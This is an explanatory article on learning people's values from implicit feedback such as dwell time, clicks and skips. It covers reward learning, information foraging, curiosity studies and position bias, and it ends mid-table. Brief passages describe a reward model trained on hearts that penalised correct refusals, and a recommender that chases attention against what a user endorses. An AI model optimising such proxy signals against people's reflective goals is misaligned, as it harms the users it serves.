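# Inferring human values from what people linger on and skip during open-ended exploration

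## What does it mean to learn a person's goals from what they browse and skip?

When people browse without a fixed task, they linger on some items and skip others. Shops, search engines and AI assistants can record much of this behaviour, including which items someone opened, how long each one stayed in view (its *dwell time*), and which ones they skipped. Whether an AI system could learn what a person wants from such records is a question in *reward learning*, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

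The field exists because people's goals are hard to write down. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes somebody wants more. Engineers who write one by hand tend to leave something out, and a system trained on it will pursue high numbers without accounting for what is missing. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat the handwritten function as one piece of evidence among many about what people want. They argue that people constantly give more evidence without meaning to. Somebody who pushes a robot away, or switches it off in a panic, shows something about what the robot should avoid. Even a tidy row of shoes by the front door is evidence, since someone took the trouble to line them up. Lingering and skipping would also be unintended evidence of this kind.

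### From behaviour back to reward

Reward learning infers what a person wants from how they behave. Given the person's behaviour and an assumed model of how wants lead to behaviour, the system searches for a reward function under which the person would probably have behaved that way. The resulting *reward model* can score outcomes the person has never encountered.

The best-known version is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives the reward function and has to find good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they assumed the observed behaviour was already optimal. They first described every reward function that would make a given way of behaving optimal, and there is generally more than one. A quantity is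 *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and later proofs show that reward is often unidentifiable from behaviour alone.

Optimal behaviour is also a lot to expect of somebody flicking through a phone. Many methods assume a noisily rational person instead, one who usually takes the better option and sometimes doesn't. The standard formula is the *Boltzmann* choice model. If C is the set of options and r(c) is the reward of option c, the person picks c with probability

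P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they are equally likely to pick any option, and when β is large they almost always pick the best one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, trace the formula to psychology and economics, where it has been called the Luce–Shepard choice rule since the late 1950s. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula by showing that it follows if we assume that a person settles, on average, for an option within a certain margin of the best, and assume as little else as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β.

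With two options and β set to 1, the formula shrinks to the *Bradley–Terry* model of pairwise choice:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If a quick pasta dish has reward 2 for someone and a slow stew has reward 1, the person picks the pasta with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. We can also use Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. Suppose we start with even odds on two hypotheses about a user, that pasta is worth one point more than stew or one point less. A single choice of pasta is 2.72 times as likely under the first hypothesis (73% against 27%), so the odds move from even to 2.72 to 1. After three such choices they are about 20 to 1, a 95% probability that the user prefers pasta. Replacing the two hypotheses with a neural network, and the odds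 with a single best fit, gives a common way of training reward models on people's comparisons.

How accurately we can infer a person's goals from their choices depends on the assumed model of how people choose. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour in a small simulated grid world. They assumed that people judge each stretch by how far it departs from the best available decisions. Nearly all recent work had instead assumed that people judge a stretch by the reward that accumulates during it, which implausibly implies that they would prefer a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit to a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. Knox and colleagues' model predicted the real choices better, and the reward functions they learned with it led to behaviour that better matched people's wishes.

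Browsing is harder to interpret than a comparison because the person may not have seen all the options. A *skip* is any item that the system showed and the person did not choose, even if the person never looked at it. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the set of options directly, a system may get the set wrong and infer the wrong reward. Suppose one recipe on a page of twenty is worth a point more than each of the others, and the user looks at only four recipes, including that one. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives it a 48% chance of a click. An analyst who assumes that the user considered all twenty would infer from that rate an advantage of about 2.8 points, nearly three times the true value.

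### Why developers want implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a ranking or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a system records while the person is doing something else, and that a developer then interprets as a sign of preference.

Implicit feedback is attractive mainly because so few people rate anything. Researchers repeat as background fact that 1–3% of users do, but the figure is poorly sourced. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models from signs of user dissatisfaction. Neither paper measured it. *DRIFT* cites a blog post that Tuomas Lounamaa published in May 2024 on the website of the company Nebuly.

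Measured rates of explicit feedback are also low, though they count different things. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation, they clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of their conversations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found thumbs on fewer than 2% of the reports from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The paper calls hearts implicit feedback, but they are explicit, since the user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart. None of these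 rates is a share of users, so none of them confirms the 1–3%.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, cautions that people who click thumbs are a self-selected group and that the exchanges they rate may differ from ordinary use. About 76% of the ratings in the October 2024 sample were thumbs-up. The feedback people type is more often negative. Nam and colleagues scored the tone of each follow-up message and found about seven negative ones for every positive one. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-4 labeled 12% of conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. These figures come from different products with different users, so the contrast is loose, but it fits an observation in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) that satisfied people often just end the conversation. Positive feedback made up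 only 1.25% of user messages in that study.

Implicit feedback is plentiful, and users can give it without stopping work. Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative signal in the tone of follow-up messages on about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Haddad and colleagues made clicks on links to papers their main measure of success, partly because clicks were better than thumbs ratings at predicting whether a user would return. But returning is also only behaviour, and a person may return to a tool out of habit or because they don't have a better one.

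### Looking something up and looking around

Much reward learning assumes that people already know what they want and that the machine only has to learn it from them. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) questions this assumption, using a distinction from research on how people use computers. In *information retrieval*, users know exactly what to find, whereas in *exploratory search* their goal is unsettled because they don't know the subject well or don't know how to get what they want.

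One user in Asta's logs asked for Anderson and Moore's paper on the stability of the Kalman filter, a method for estimating the state of a moving system. Another typed "GLP-1 and diabetes". Haddad and colleagues class the first as a search for a specific paper and the second as broad exploration of a topic, which was among the most common purposes they found.

Someone looking for the Kalman paper skips every other result because it is the wrong paper, and may find many of them interesting on another day. Those skips are much stronger evidence about the current task than about the person. Someone in *open-ended exploration* looks through options without a fixed target, partly to find out what there is and what they want. Their skips may reflect their taste more closely, but their clicks are harder to interpret. They may open an item to learn about it, which Dennler and colleagues call an *exploratory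 action*, and like it less afterwards. If a developer puts that click straight into the Boltzmann formula, the item's estimated reward goes up, even though the person only wanted to learn about it. The reward may also change while the system is learning it, since twenty minutes of looking at kitchens can change what someone wants from a kitchen. Dennler and colleagues collected and used such data by letting people freely try out a robot's sounds, videos and head movements.

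### From value to logged event

Several steps separate what a person values from what a computer records about their browsing:

value → current goal → interest in an item → attention → logged event

A person's values and circumstances together give them a goal for the moment, and that goal makes some items interesting. Interest draws their attention to those items, though everything else on the screen competes for it, and the log sometimes records a trace of that attention. To learn values from browsing, a system has to reason backward through these steps, from the log to the person's values.

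Suppose a man has decided to eat less meat because of climate change. One evening he spends half an hour looking at beef recipes in an app because he will be cooking for his father-in-law, who likes beef. The app's log closely matches his goal for that evening but hardly reflects his values.

What interests him can also differ from what serves his goal. He opens a recipe for a seven-tier wedding cake, which he will never bake, to see how anyone gets it to stand up. He scrolls past a *daube*, a French beef stew that would suit Friday perfectly, because he does not know the word.

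The page has a recipe for short ribs further down that he would have saved at once, but he never scrolls that far, and the app records a skip. Layout affects people's attention even when they have agreed to read the material. Chang and colleagues used webcams to track people's gaze as they read pairs of chatbot answers side by side. They found that people read the left answer faster than the right one and concentrated on different parts of each.

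A log can only record what the device detects, which may not match what held the person's attention. The man reads a short recipe from start to finish in the preview but never taps it, so the log shows no click. Then a recipe for liver stays open for eleven minutes while he answers the door. Finer measurements, such as mouse tracking, help only some of the time. In Chang and colleagues' data, the mouse followed the eyes closely when an answer was long enough to need scrolling, but only weakly when it was short.

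Explicit feedback also requires interpretation. Han and colleagues noticed that people often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, and that a model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Nam and colleagues similarly note that tone can mislead, since a developer can be pleased with a subtly wrong answer or annoyed by a correct one.

### Features, preferences and values

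How much these breaks matter depends on what one hopes to learn. The most modest aim is to find out which *features* matter to people. A feature is any measurable property of an item, such as a recipe's cooking time or, in an example from Dennler and colleagues, how dog-like a robot's behaviour is. Stopping and skipping only need to vary with the feature, and the system need not know whether people want more or less of it. One cook lingers over chilli because she loves it and another because he has to avoid it, and chilli matters to both. Pooling data from many people can also average out occasional interruptions, such as a doorbell, but not errors that push everyone's behaviour in the same direction, such as those caused by a layout that favours large photographs.

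Predicting which of two items a particular person prefers is harder. The system has to distinguish someone who loves chilli from someone who dreads it, and an item the person rejected from one they never saw. But the prediction is easy to check, because someone can show the person both items and ask which they prefer.

Learning what someone values is harder still, because the target is an *endorsed preference*. This is what the person would want on reflection, which may differ from what holds their attention. If asked on Sunday evening, the man with the recipe app might well confirm that he preferred every beef dish he opened to every lentil dish he skipped. A model that had learned those preferences perfectly could fill next week's menu with beef and leave him further from what he had decided to do than he was before he installed the app.

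## Why do people linger on some things and leave others?

The Boltzmann formula covers which option a person picks, but not how long they stay with it. The best-developed account of staying and leaving comes from ecology, where it began with the study of how animals look for food. A thrush in a berry bush eats quickly at first and more slowly as the bush empties, and at some point it would do better to fly to another bush. Ecologists developed *optimal foraging theory* in the 1970s to calculate when that point comes and which foods are worth the effort. The theory assumes that evolution has favoured animals that get the most food for their time and effort.

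In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) applied the same mathematics to people looking through documents, with useful information in place of calories. In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) set out their *information foraging theory* at length, with models of how long people stay with a group of items, which items they take up, and how they judge an item before opening it.

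In this theory, a document's value is whatever it adds to the task that sent the person looking, so the same page can be very valuable one day and worthless the next. Pirolli and Card used the optimum to describe which behavior would work best in a given environment. They did not think that people solve equations while they browse, and they left open how close people come to the optimum.

### When to leave

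A *patch* is a group of items that lie close together, with a gap before the next group. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a review for Canada's defence research agency, notes that a patch can be a web page, a whole site or a directory, depending on the level of analysis. A recipe can also be a patch, with its photograph, ingredients and steps as the items. Most patches yield less over time because the useful parts run out or start to repeat what the reader has already seen.

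According to the ecologist Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem*, a forager should leave such a patch when the patch's rate of gain falls to the average rate for the surroundings, counting travel time between patches. After that, each extra second in the patch brings in less than a typical second elsewhere.

To turn this into a reading time, we need a formula for the gain. Say that after t seconds a recipe has given somebody

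g(t) = G(1 − e^(−t/τ))

points of value. G is the total they would get if they stayed forever, and τ sets how slowly it arrives (they have 63% of the total after τ seconds). The rate of gain at time t is (G/τ)e^(−t/τ). If we set this equal to E, the average rate in the surroundings, and solve for t, we get the best time to leave:

t* = τ ln(G / (τE))

With G = 10, τ = 10 seconds and E = 0.2 points per second, the best stay is 16.1 seconds. The table shows how the best stay changes when each number changes.

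| Case | G | τ (seconds) | E (points per second) | Best stay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 16.1 |
| Recipe worth twice as much | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 23.0 |
| Surroundings half as good | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 23.0 |
| Both twice as good | 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 16.1 |
| Value arrives half as fast | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 18.3 |
| Value arrives a quarter as fast | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 8.9 |

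A dull alternative lengthens a stay as much as doubling the item's value does. From the 23 seconds alone, we can't tell whether a cook loves this recipe or is stuck on a poor site. If the recipe and its surroundings both become twice as good, the stay doesn't change. So even for a perfect forager, reading time measures an item's value only relative to what else is available.

Slowness can lengthen or shorten a stay. When the value arrives half as fast, the person stays a little longer. When it arrives a quarter as fast, they leave after nine seconds, because the recipe yields so little at the start that the surroundings soon offer more. At τ = 50 seconds, the recipe never yields more than the surroundings do, so the best stay is zero. A long, slow essay can therefore lose a reader who would eventually have got as much from it as from a short one.

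The surrounding rate E also depends on how long people take to get from one item to the next. Suppose every recipe on a site is like the one at the starting point. A stay of 16.1 seconds yields 8 points, so an average of 0.2 points per second means that people spend about 24 seconds between recipes, searching and waiting for pages to load. If a redesign cuts that gap to 5 seconds, the best stay falls to 8.6 seconds. If the next recipe is one swipe and one second away, the best stay falls to 4.2 seconds. The recipes and people's tastes haven't changed, but a developer who took dwell time as a measure of liking would conclude that the redesign had made people like the recipes less.

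Pirolli and Card found a similar case in their test system, Scatter/Gather, which sorted a large document collection into groups on related subjects. When a user opened a group, the program listed its titles in no useful order. Relevant titles were as likely to be at the bottom as at the top, so users found them at a steady rate and had no good moment to leave before the end of the list. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the program put the most relevant titles first, users would find more per minute and should leave each group sooner, so a shorter stay would be a sign that the system was working better for them.

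### Skipping something one likes

The *diet model* covers the earlier decision of whether to take up an item at all. Ecologists use it to predict which prey an animal will chase and which it will ignore. The model ranks items by *profitability*, an item's value divided by the time it takes to deal with it. The forager should add kinds of item to its diet from the top of the ranking down, as long as the next kind's profitability is at least the rate at which it already gains value from the better ones.

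An article about bread might be worth 6 points to someone and take 30 seconds to read. If the surroundings yield 0.3 points per second, spending those 30 seconds elsewhere would bring in 9 points, so the person should skip the article even though they would have enjoyed it. If the surroundings yield only 0.1 points per second, the same time elsewhere would bring in 3 points, so they should read it. If they chose well, the skip in the richer setting shows only that the article was worth less than 9 points to them, not that they dislike bread or would skip the article tomorrow.

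Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's in which a woman runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10. One junk email in a hundred saves her $10, so the average one is worth 10 cents. Either kind takes a minute to read. To find out whether she should read the junk, we need her rate of gain from orders alone. *Holling's disc equation*, another loan from ecology, gives it:

R = λg / (1 + λh)

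Here λ is the number of orders that arrive per minute of waiting, g is what each is worth and h is how many minutes it takes to handle. When she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, λ is 1/240 and R is about 4 cents a minute. Reading junk mail pays 10 cents a minute, so she should read it. When business improves to one order an hour, R rises to about 16 cents a minute and she should ignore the junk mail, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

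In the diet model, whether a forager takes a kind of item depends on that kind's profitability and on the supply of better kinds, not on how common it is. If an app responds to skipped bread articles by showing more of them, people will probably skip those too. But if the app runs out of good stew recipes, people may start reading about bread, which will look like a new interest in the log.

The model also predicts that a forager takes a given kind of item either every time or never, which nobody should expect of real people. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists the assumptions ecologists need to get this result. The animal recognises each type of prey on sight, already knows what it is worth and how often it turns up, and makes no use of anything it learns on the way. These conditions are hard to meet for someone who is exploring because they don't yet know what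 is there.

### Judging an item from its label

People usually have to decide whether to open something before they know what is inside. *Information scent* is the value they expect from it, judged by what they can already see, such as a title, thumbnail or link text. The man from the previous section was looking for a dish just like the *daube*, but he scrolled past it because the word had no scent for him.

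Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned scent into a number so that they could test the theory on people using the web. One of their examples is a person who wants to know about "medical treatments for cancer" and comes across a link with the words *cell*, *patient*, *dose* and *beam*. Fu and Pirolli took each word of the goal together with each word of the link, and used large collections of text to estimate how strongly one predicts the other. Words that often appear together, such as *medical* and *patient*, get a high score. The scent of the link is the weighted sum of these scores over all the pairs:

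scent = sum over goal words i and link words j of (W · S_ji)

S_ji is the strength of the association. W is the attention each word of the link receives, which shrinks as the link gets longer. Fu and Pirolli predict clicks by replacing the reward in the Boltzmann formula with scent and setting β to 1. In their model, a click depends on what the person expects from the link, and the page's actual content can only affect what the person does next. The associations come from text in general, so the scores describe an average reader and would give *daube* the same scent for a French chef as for the man who had never seen the word.

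### How closely web users follow the theory

Fu and Pirolli first tried their model on four people, who each did two tasks on the open web while thinking aloud and having their eye movements tracked. One task was to find a shop selling a set of film posters, and the other was to find the date of a comedy show. Of the 91 links the participants clicked, 19 had the highest scent on their page and another 15 had the second highest. Only two were the first link on the page, so people were not just clicking whatever came at the top.

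The same test was much less informative about leaving. According to foraging theory, people should leave a site when its scent drops below what they expect elsewhere. The average scent did fall just before people left, and some said things like "maybe I should try another search engine". But the participants left too few sites for the drop to be distinguishable from chance (p = 0.56).

A larger test used records of 74 people looking for answers on either Yahoo's help pages or the internal site of the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Fu and Pirolli kept 590 sessions after discarding unsuitable ones. They compared how well three models accounted for the number of times people clicked each link. The first used only the position of links on the page. The second assumed that people read every link and favour the one with the most scent. The third assumed that people read the links in order and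 may choose a good one before reaching the end. It also assumed that they become more likely to go back as the average scent of the links they have read falls below that of earlier pages, a rough version of Charnov's rule.

| Model | Variation in clicks explained, Yahoo | Variation in clicks explained, PARC |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 45% | 3% |
| Scent of every link | 62% | 35% |
| Scent, reading in order and settling for good enough | 91% | 69% |

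The third model also explained 80% of the variation in how often people went back from each page at Yahoo, and 73% at PARC. This supports the leaving rule better than the first test did. But Fu and Pirolli made this test easier by leaving out the 30% of pages with the fewest visits and by returning the model to the participant's path whenever it took a different link. The fit therefore reflects what people do in common on popular pages. The model did worst on choices that only one or two people made, where individual taste would be most visible.

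The gap between the second and third models shows how people's choices differ from the optimal ones. Finding the best link on a page means reading them all. Participants tended to *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. At PARC, of the 16 links that people often clicked but the second model missed, 13 were ones they came across early. Most of the links that the model favoured but people ignored had strong scent but were at the bottom of the page.

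Settling early can make people miss what they are looking for. On four of the eight PARC tasks, no participant succeeded. The model that read every link found the right page in 7% to 24% of its attempts at those tasks, while the model that satisficed never did. In the failed sessions, participants presumably skipped links that led to what they wanted. Someone inferring values from those skips would have treated them as evidence that the participants didn't want it.

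People seem to use shortcuts for leaving as well. Bryant describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which participants were sensitive to their rate of gain and tended to switch tasks when it dropped too low. The experimenters connected this to simple rules from animal foraging: leaving after a fixed time, after a fixed number of finds, after too long without a find, or once finds come too slowly. What someone's dwell times reveal depends heavily on which rule they use. If they leave once finds come too slowly, a longer stay usually means that the patch was yielding more. If they leave after a fixed time, they stay equally long in every patch however good it is, and any differences between dwell times are noise.

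### When the unknown is the attraction

Everyone in Fu and Pirolli's tests had a question to answer, and having the goal in words made it possible to calculate scent. A person who opens a recipe app on a slow evening hasn't stated a goal, and part of what they gain may be finding out what recipes exist. Psychologists study this kind of gain as curiosity.

According to George Loewenstein's *information gap* theory, people become curious when they notice a difference between what they know and what they want to know, and they then look for information to close the gap. The man who opened the recipe for a seven-tier wedding cake had such a gap because he could see that the cake stood up but didn't know how. Once he has read that dowels support the tiers, he can leave without wanting to bake the cake any more than he did before.

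Later accounts add that people also need to expect to learn something from looking. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) discusses several of these accounts and reports a result that fits poorly with the diet model. In that model, an item that takes longer to deal with is less profitable and so less attractive, but in the study, the effort people expected to spend did not affect how curious they were. Effort may still determine whether they act on their curiosity, in which case people could skip an item that interests them as much as one they click.

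Curiosity can pull people away from the option that currently looks best. The *Horizon Task*, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, measures this with pairs of slot machines. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* explains that each machine's payouts vary around its own average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the averages can change between games. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, which in some games reveal three payouts from one machine and only one from the other. The player then chooses freely for either one play or six. With one play left, the player can't use any new information and should take whichever machine looks better. With six, trying the less familiar machine may show that it's the better one, and the player can then choose it in the remaining plays.

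*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that people change their choices in two ways when they have more plays ahead of them. They pick the less familiar machine more often, which psychologists call *directed exploration*, and they become less predictable in general, which is *random exploration*. In the Boltzmann formula, directed exploration would look like extra reward for the less familiar machine, and random exploration would look like a lower β. A system that assumed players always went for the best immediate payout would infer that they liked the less familiar machine more in long games than in short ones, even though the games differ only in how many plays are left. Browsing usually resembles the long game, since people can nearly always look at another item or come back another day.

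How much people explore also depends on the person and the occasion. According to the title of the first of these papers, directed exploration varies with how steeply people discount future rewards, but random exploration does not. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites experiments in which people explored less when they were short of time or had something else on their mind. For example, a commuter who taps only familiar dishes on a crowded train may try new ones on Saturday.

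### Staying while there is something to learn

People playing slot machines will pay for information they can use. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) looked at what people choose to learn about when learning earns them nothing. The study analysed 382 people playing an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined which food a monster liked. Two other families had harder rules. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn, but the players didn't know that.

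After 15 practice turns with each family, everyone had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers asked 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 players, who had no such instructions, spent 23% of their turns on the random family and 33% on the easiest one, which they chose most often.

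The first group probably spent the most time on the monsters with no rule because they were still getting those guesses wrong and thought they ought to keep trying, not because they liked those monsters best. The instruction changed the purpose of the activity, and the time people spent on it changed accordingly. The instruction also helped in some respects, since 88 of the 196 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186.

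Ten and colleagues then asked what drove each player's choices. They considered two quantities, both calculated from the player's last 15 guesses about a family. One was the share of correct guesses. The other was *learning progress*, or how much that share had changed between the earlier and later guesses. They gave each family a score,

U = w_PC · (share correct) + w_LP · (learning progress),

and fitted the two weights to each player, using a version of the Boltzmann formula to turn scores into choices. Because the weights can be negative, a player may be drawn to families they get wrong. The version with both quantities beat versions with either one alone for 71% of the players who had the learning instruction and 74% of the rest, even after a penalty for the extra weight. Its lead was clear (at least two points on the usual scale for such comparisons) for about 60%. Learning progress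 therefore helps to explain the choices of most people, but by no means everyone.

Players with the learning instruction tended to favour families they got wrong, and players without it tended to favour families they got right, but the weight on learning progress was about the same in both groups. Players whose choices depended mainly on progress spent less time on the random family than those who mainly sought out difficulty, and more of them mastered all three learnable families (64% against 35%). This suggests that two people can linger on the same difficult thing for different reasons, one for the progress they are making and the other for the difficulty itself. Their dwell times might be identical at first and differ only once it is clear that no progress is possible.

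The game was less free than browsing. Players had only four families to choose from and had to complete all 250 turns for their dollar, so they couldn't go somewhere else, as people online constantly do. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing when people leave. It let people move among environments containing sequences of events that were noisy but learnable, and they were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. This resembles Charnov's rule, with learning in place of food, and it gives people a reason to leave something they still like when they have nothing more to learn about it. Both how much people expected to learn in a place and how new it looked influenced where they went next. An unusual photograph could presumably draw some people to a recipe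 in the same way, whatever the dish.

### Choosing to look at unpleasant things

Curiosity can also lead people to things they find unpleasant. In *Choosing the negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) tested whether people would choose to see pictures of death, violence and harm when they could easily avoid them. In the first main study, 50 students in Amsterdam each saw 60 different pairs of small pictures. Each pair appeared side by side for two seconds, and the student then picked one picture to view in full size for four seconds. Some pairs put a disturbing picture next to a neutral one, such as a household object or a building.

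Students chose scenes of people suffering or committing violence over neutral pictures 62% of the time. They chose close-ups of injuries and corpses 43% of the time, and threatening animals 35%. In a later study that replaced the small pictures with written descriptions, participants chose violent social scenes 67% of the time, so eye-catching images alone don't explain the choices. The students had to choose one picture from each pair, and a warning about shocking material may have kept the most reluctant people away. Even so, many repeatedly chose to look at things that hardly anyone would want more of in their life.

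The alternative mattered here as well. When Oosterwijk paired the violent scenes with pleasant pictures of people instead of neutral ones, the share of choices that went to the violent scenes fell from 58% to 43% in one study and from 67% to 47% in another. Whether participants seemed to prefer violence therefore depended on which type of pair an observer saw.

Oosterwijk measured choices because she did not trust viewing time as a sign of curiosity. Earlier studies had found that people look longer at negative pictures than at neutral ones, but long looks can also come from anxiety. People with a phobia of spiders, for example, have trouble looking away from a picture of one. Choices can miss curiosity, too. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020), a brain-imaging study with a similar choice task, points out that a person can be curious about a disturbing picture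 and still decide not to look, because they doubt they could cope with it. In a browsing log, that person looks the same as someone who skipped the picture out of disinterest, while the person with the phobia may have the longest dwell time.

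## What do clicks and skips show once page order is taken into account?

People click more on items near the top of a page, partly because they look there first. *Position bias* means that an item's place on the screen affects whether people look at it or choose it, regardless of its worth. Researchers have studied it most closely in web search, where results come in a ranked list and companies have billions of clicks to learn from.

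### Tracking people's eyes as they search

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had 34 students at Cornell University answer ten questions using Google. Five questions involved finding a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five involved finding a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students typed their own queries while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The tracker produced usable data for 29 of them.

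The students looked at the top two results about equally often, usually within their first few glances. They looked at the third result less, and attention dropped again after the sixth, where most of them had to scroll. Their clicks were much more uneven, with the top result receiving far more first clicks than the second.

Students mostly read down the page but didn't read everything. When they clicked the third result, they had already looked at the second result in 83% of cases and the first in 74%. About half the time, they looked at the result just below the one they clicked. The true figures are probably a little higher, since the eye tracker sometimes missed a look even at the result the student clicked.

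In a second experiment with 22 more students, the researchers intercepted Google's pages and reordered the results for some students. Of the 16 students with usable eye tracking, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 on normal pages and 4.03 on reversed ones. On reversed ten-result pages, the average would have stayed at 2.66 if only position had mattered, and risen to 8.34 if students had clicked the same results in their new places. The actual average was about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34. That fraction is very rough because the reversed group had only five people, but it suggests that content mattered and that position mattered a great deal.

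### Trust bias and quality bias

To find out whether students were simply choosing the better result, the researchers showed the results in random order to five other people, who ranked them by how promising they looked for answering the question. The table covers the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Result the judges preferred | Normal pages: clicks on top, second | Swapped pages: clicks on top, second |
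|---|---|---|
| Top | 19, 1 | 15, 1 |
| Second | 5, 2 | 10, 7 |
| Neither | 9, 1 | 11, 3 |

When judges rated the top result better, students almost always clicked it. When the judges rated the second result better, students still clicked the top one more often than not. When the judges saw no difference, 20 of 24 clicks went to the top result.

Joachims and colleagues called this *trust bias*, on the theory that students relied on Google to put the best result first. A longer account of the experiments by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, treats the influence of position as established but trust as a conjecture. Satisficing could also explain part of the pattern. In the first experiment, students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the top one, so they often chose the top result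 without comparing the two.

Students also clicked worse results when the whole page was worse, an effect Joachims and colleagues called *quality bias*. The average rank that judges gave the clicked results, where 1 is best, was 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed pages. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the others the person had considered, and the same result might get no clicks on a better page.

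Position may matter less for some people. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski report a similar experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. When they reversed the order of the results, about half of first clicks went to the bottom result, which Google had ranked first. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but much less on what they clicked. Most of the students were studying library science or a related subject, which may have made them unusually careful searchers. The students also rated the results after each task, so they may have given higher ratings to results they had already chosen.

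### Comparing a click with what the person passed over

A click depends on the alternatives, so Joachims and colleagues tried treating it as a comparison between results. If someone clicks the third result and not the second, they have probably seen both and preferred the third. The researchers tested several such rules by checking how often each agreed with a judge on pairs where the judge preferred one result.

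| Rule | First experiment | Second experiment, all pages | Second experiment, reversed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| The last result clicked beats every skipped result above it | 83.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| A clicked result beats a skipped result just above it | 82.3% | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked result just below it | 84.1% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
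| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2% | 46.9% | 28.6% |

The rules about skipped results above a click did about as well as anyone could expect, given that two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time in the first experiment and 82.5% in the second. The rules also stayed accurate when Google's order was reversed. They agreed with the judges slightly less often when the judges read the web pages themselves instead of the short descriptions in the results (78.2% for the first rule), presumably because some descriptions made the pages sound better than they were.

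The rule about the result just below a click looks best in the first experiment, but it always agrees with the existing order. It would be right 62.4% of the time even if someone clicked the top result every time without reading anything. The rules about skipped results above a click avoid this problem because they use only clicks that go against the order. However, clicks on the top result, the most common kind, therefore give them no information.

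These rules still count some unseen results as rejected, since students didn't look at everything above their clicks. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because several comparisons often come from the same page and all the comparisons in the last column come from five people. Every student had a question to answer, so a judge could tell which results were relevant, but a judge couldn't rank recipes for somebody who is browsing to see what they might like.

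### From looking to clicking

A *click model* describes how position and content combine to produce clicks. Most click models start from the *examination hypothesis*, which holds that people click an item only if they look at it and find it appealing. *Examination* is the event that the person looked. In the *position-based model*, the chance of examination depends only on the item's rank:

P(click on item d at rank k) = e_k · a_d

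Here e_k is the probability that someone examines rank k, and a_d is the appeal of item d, the probability that someone who examines it will click.

Suppose an app always shows recipe A at rank 1 and recipe B at rank 5.

| Recipe | Examined | Appeal | Click rate | Click rate ÷ examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at rank 1 | 90% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.2 |
| B, at rank 5 | 20% | 0.6 | 12% | 0.6 |

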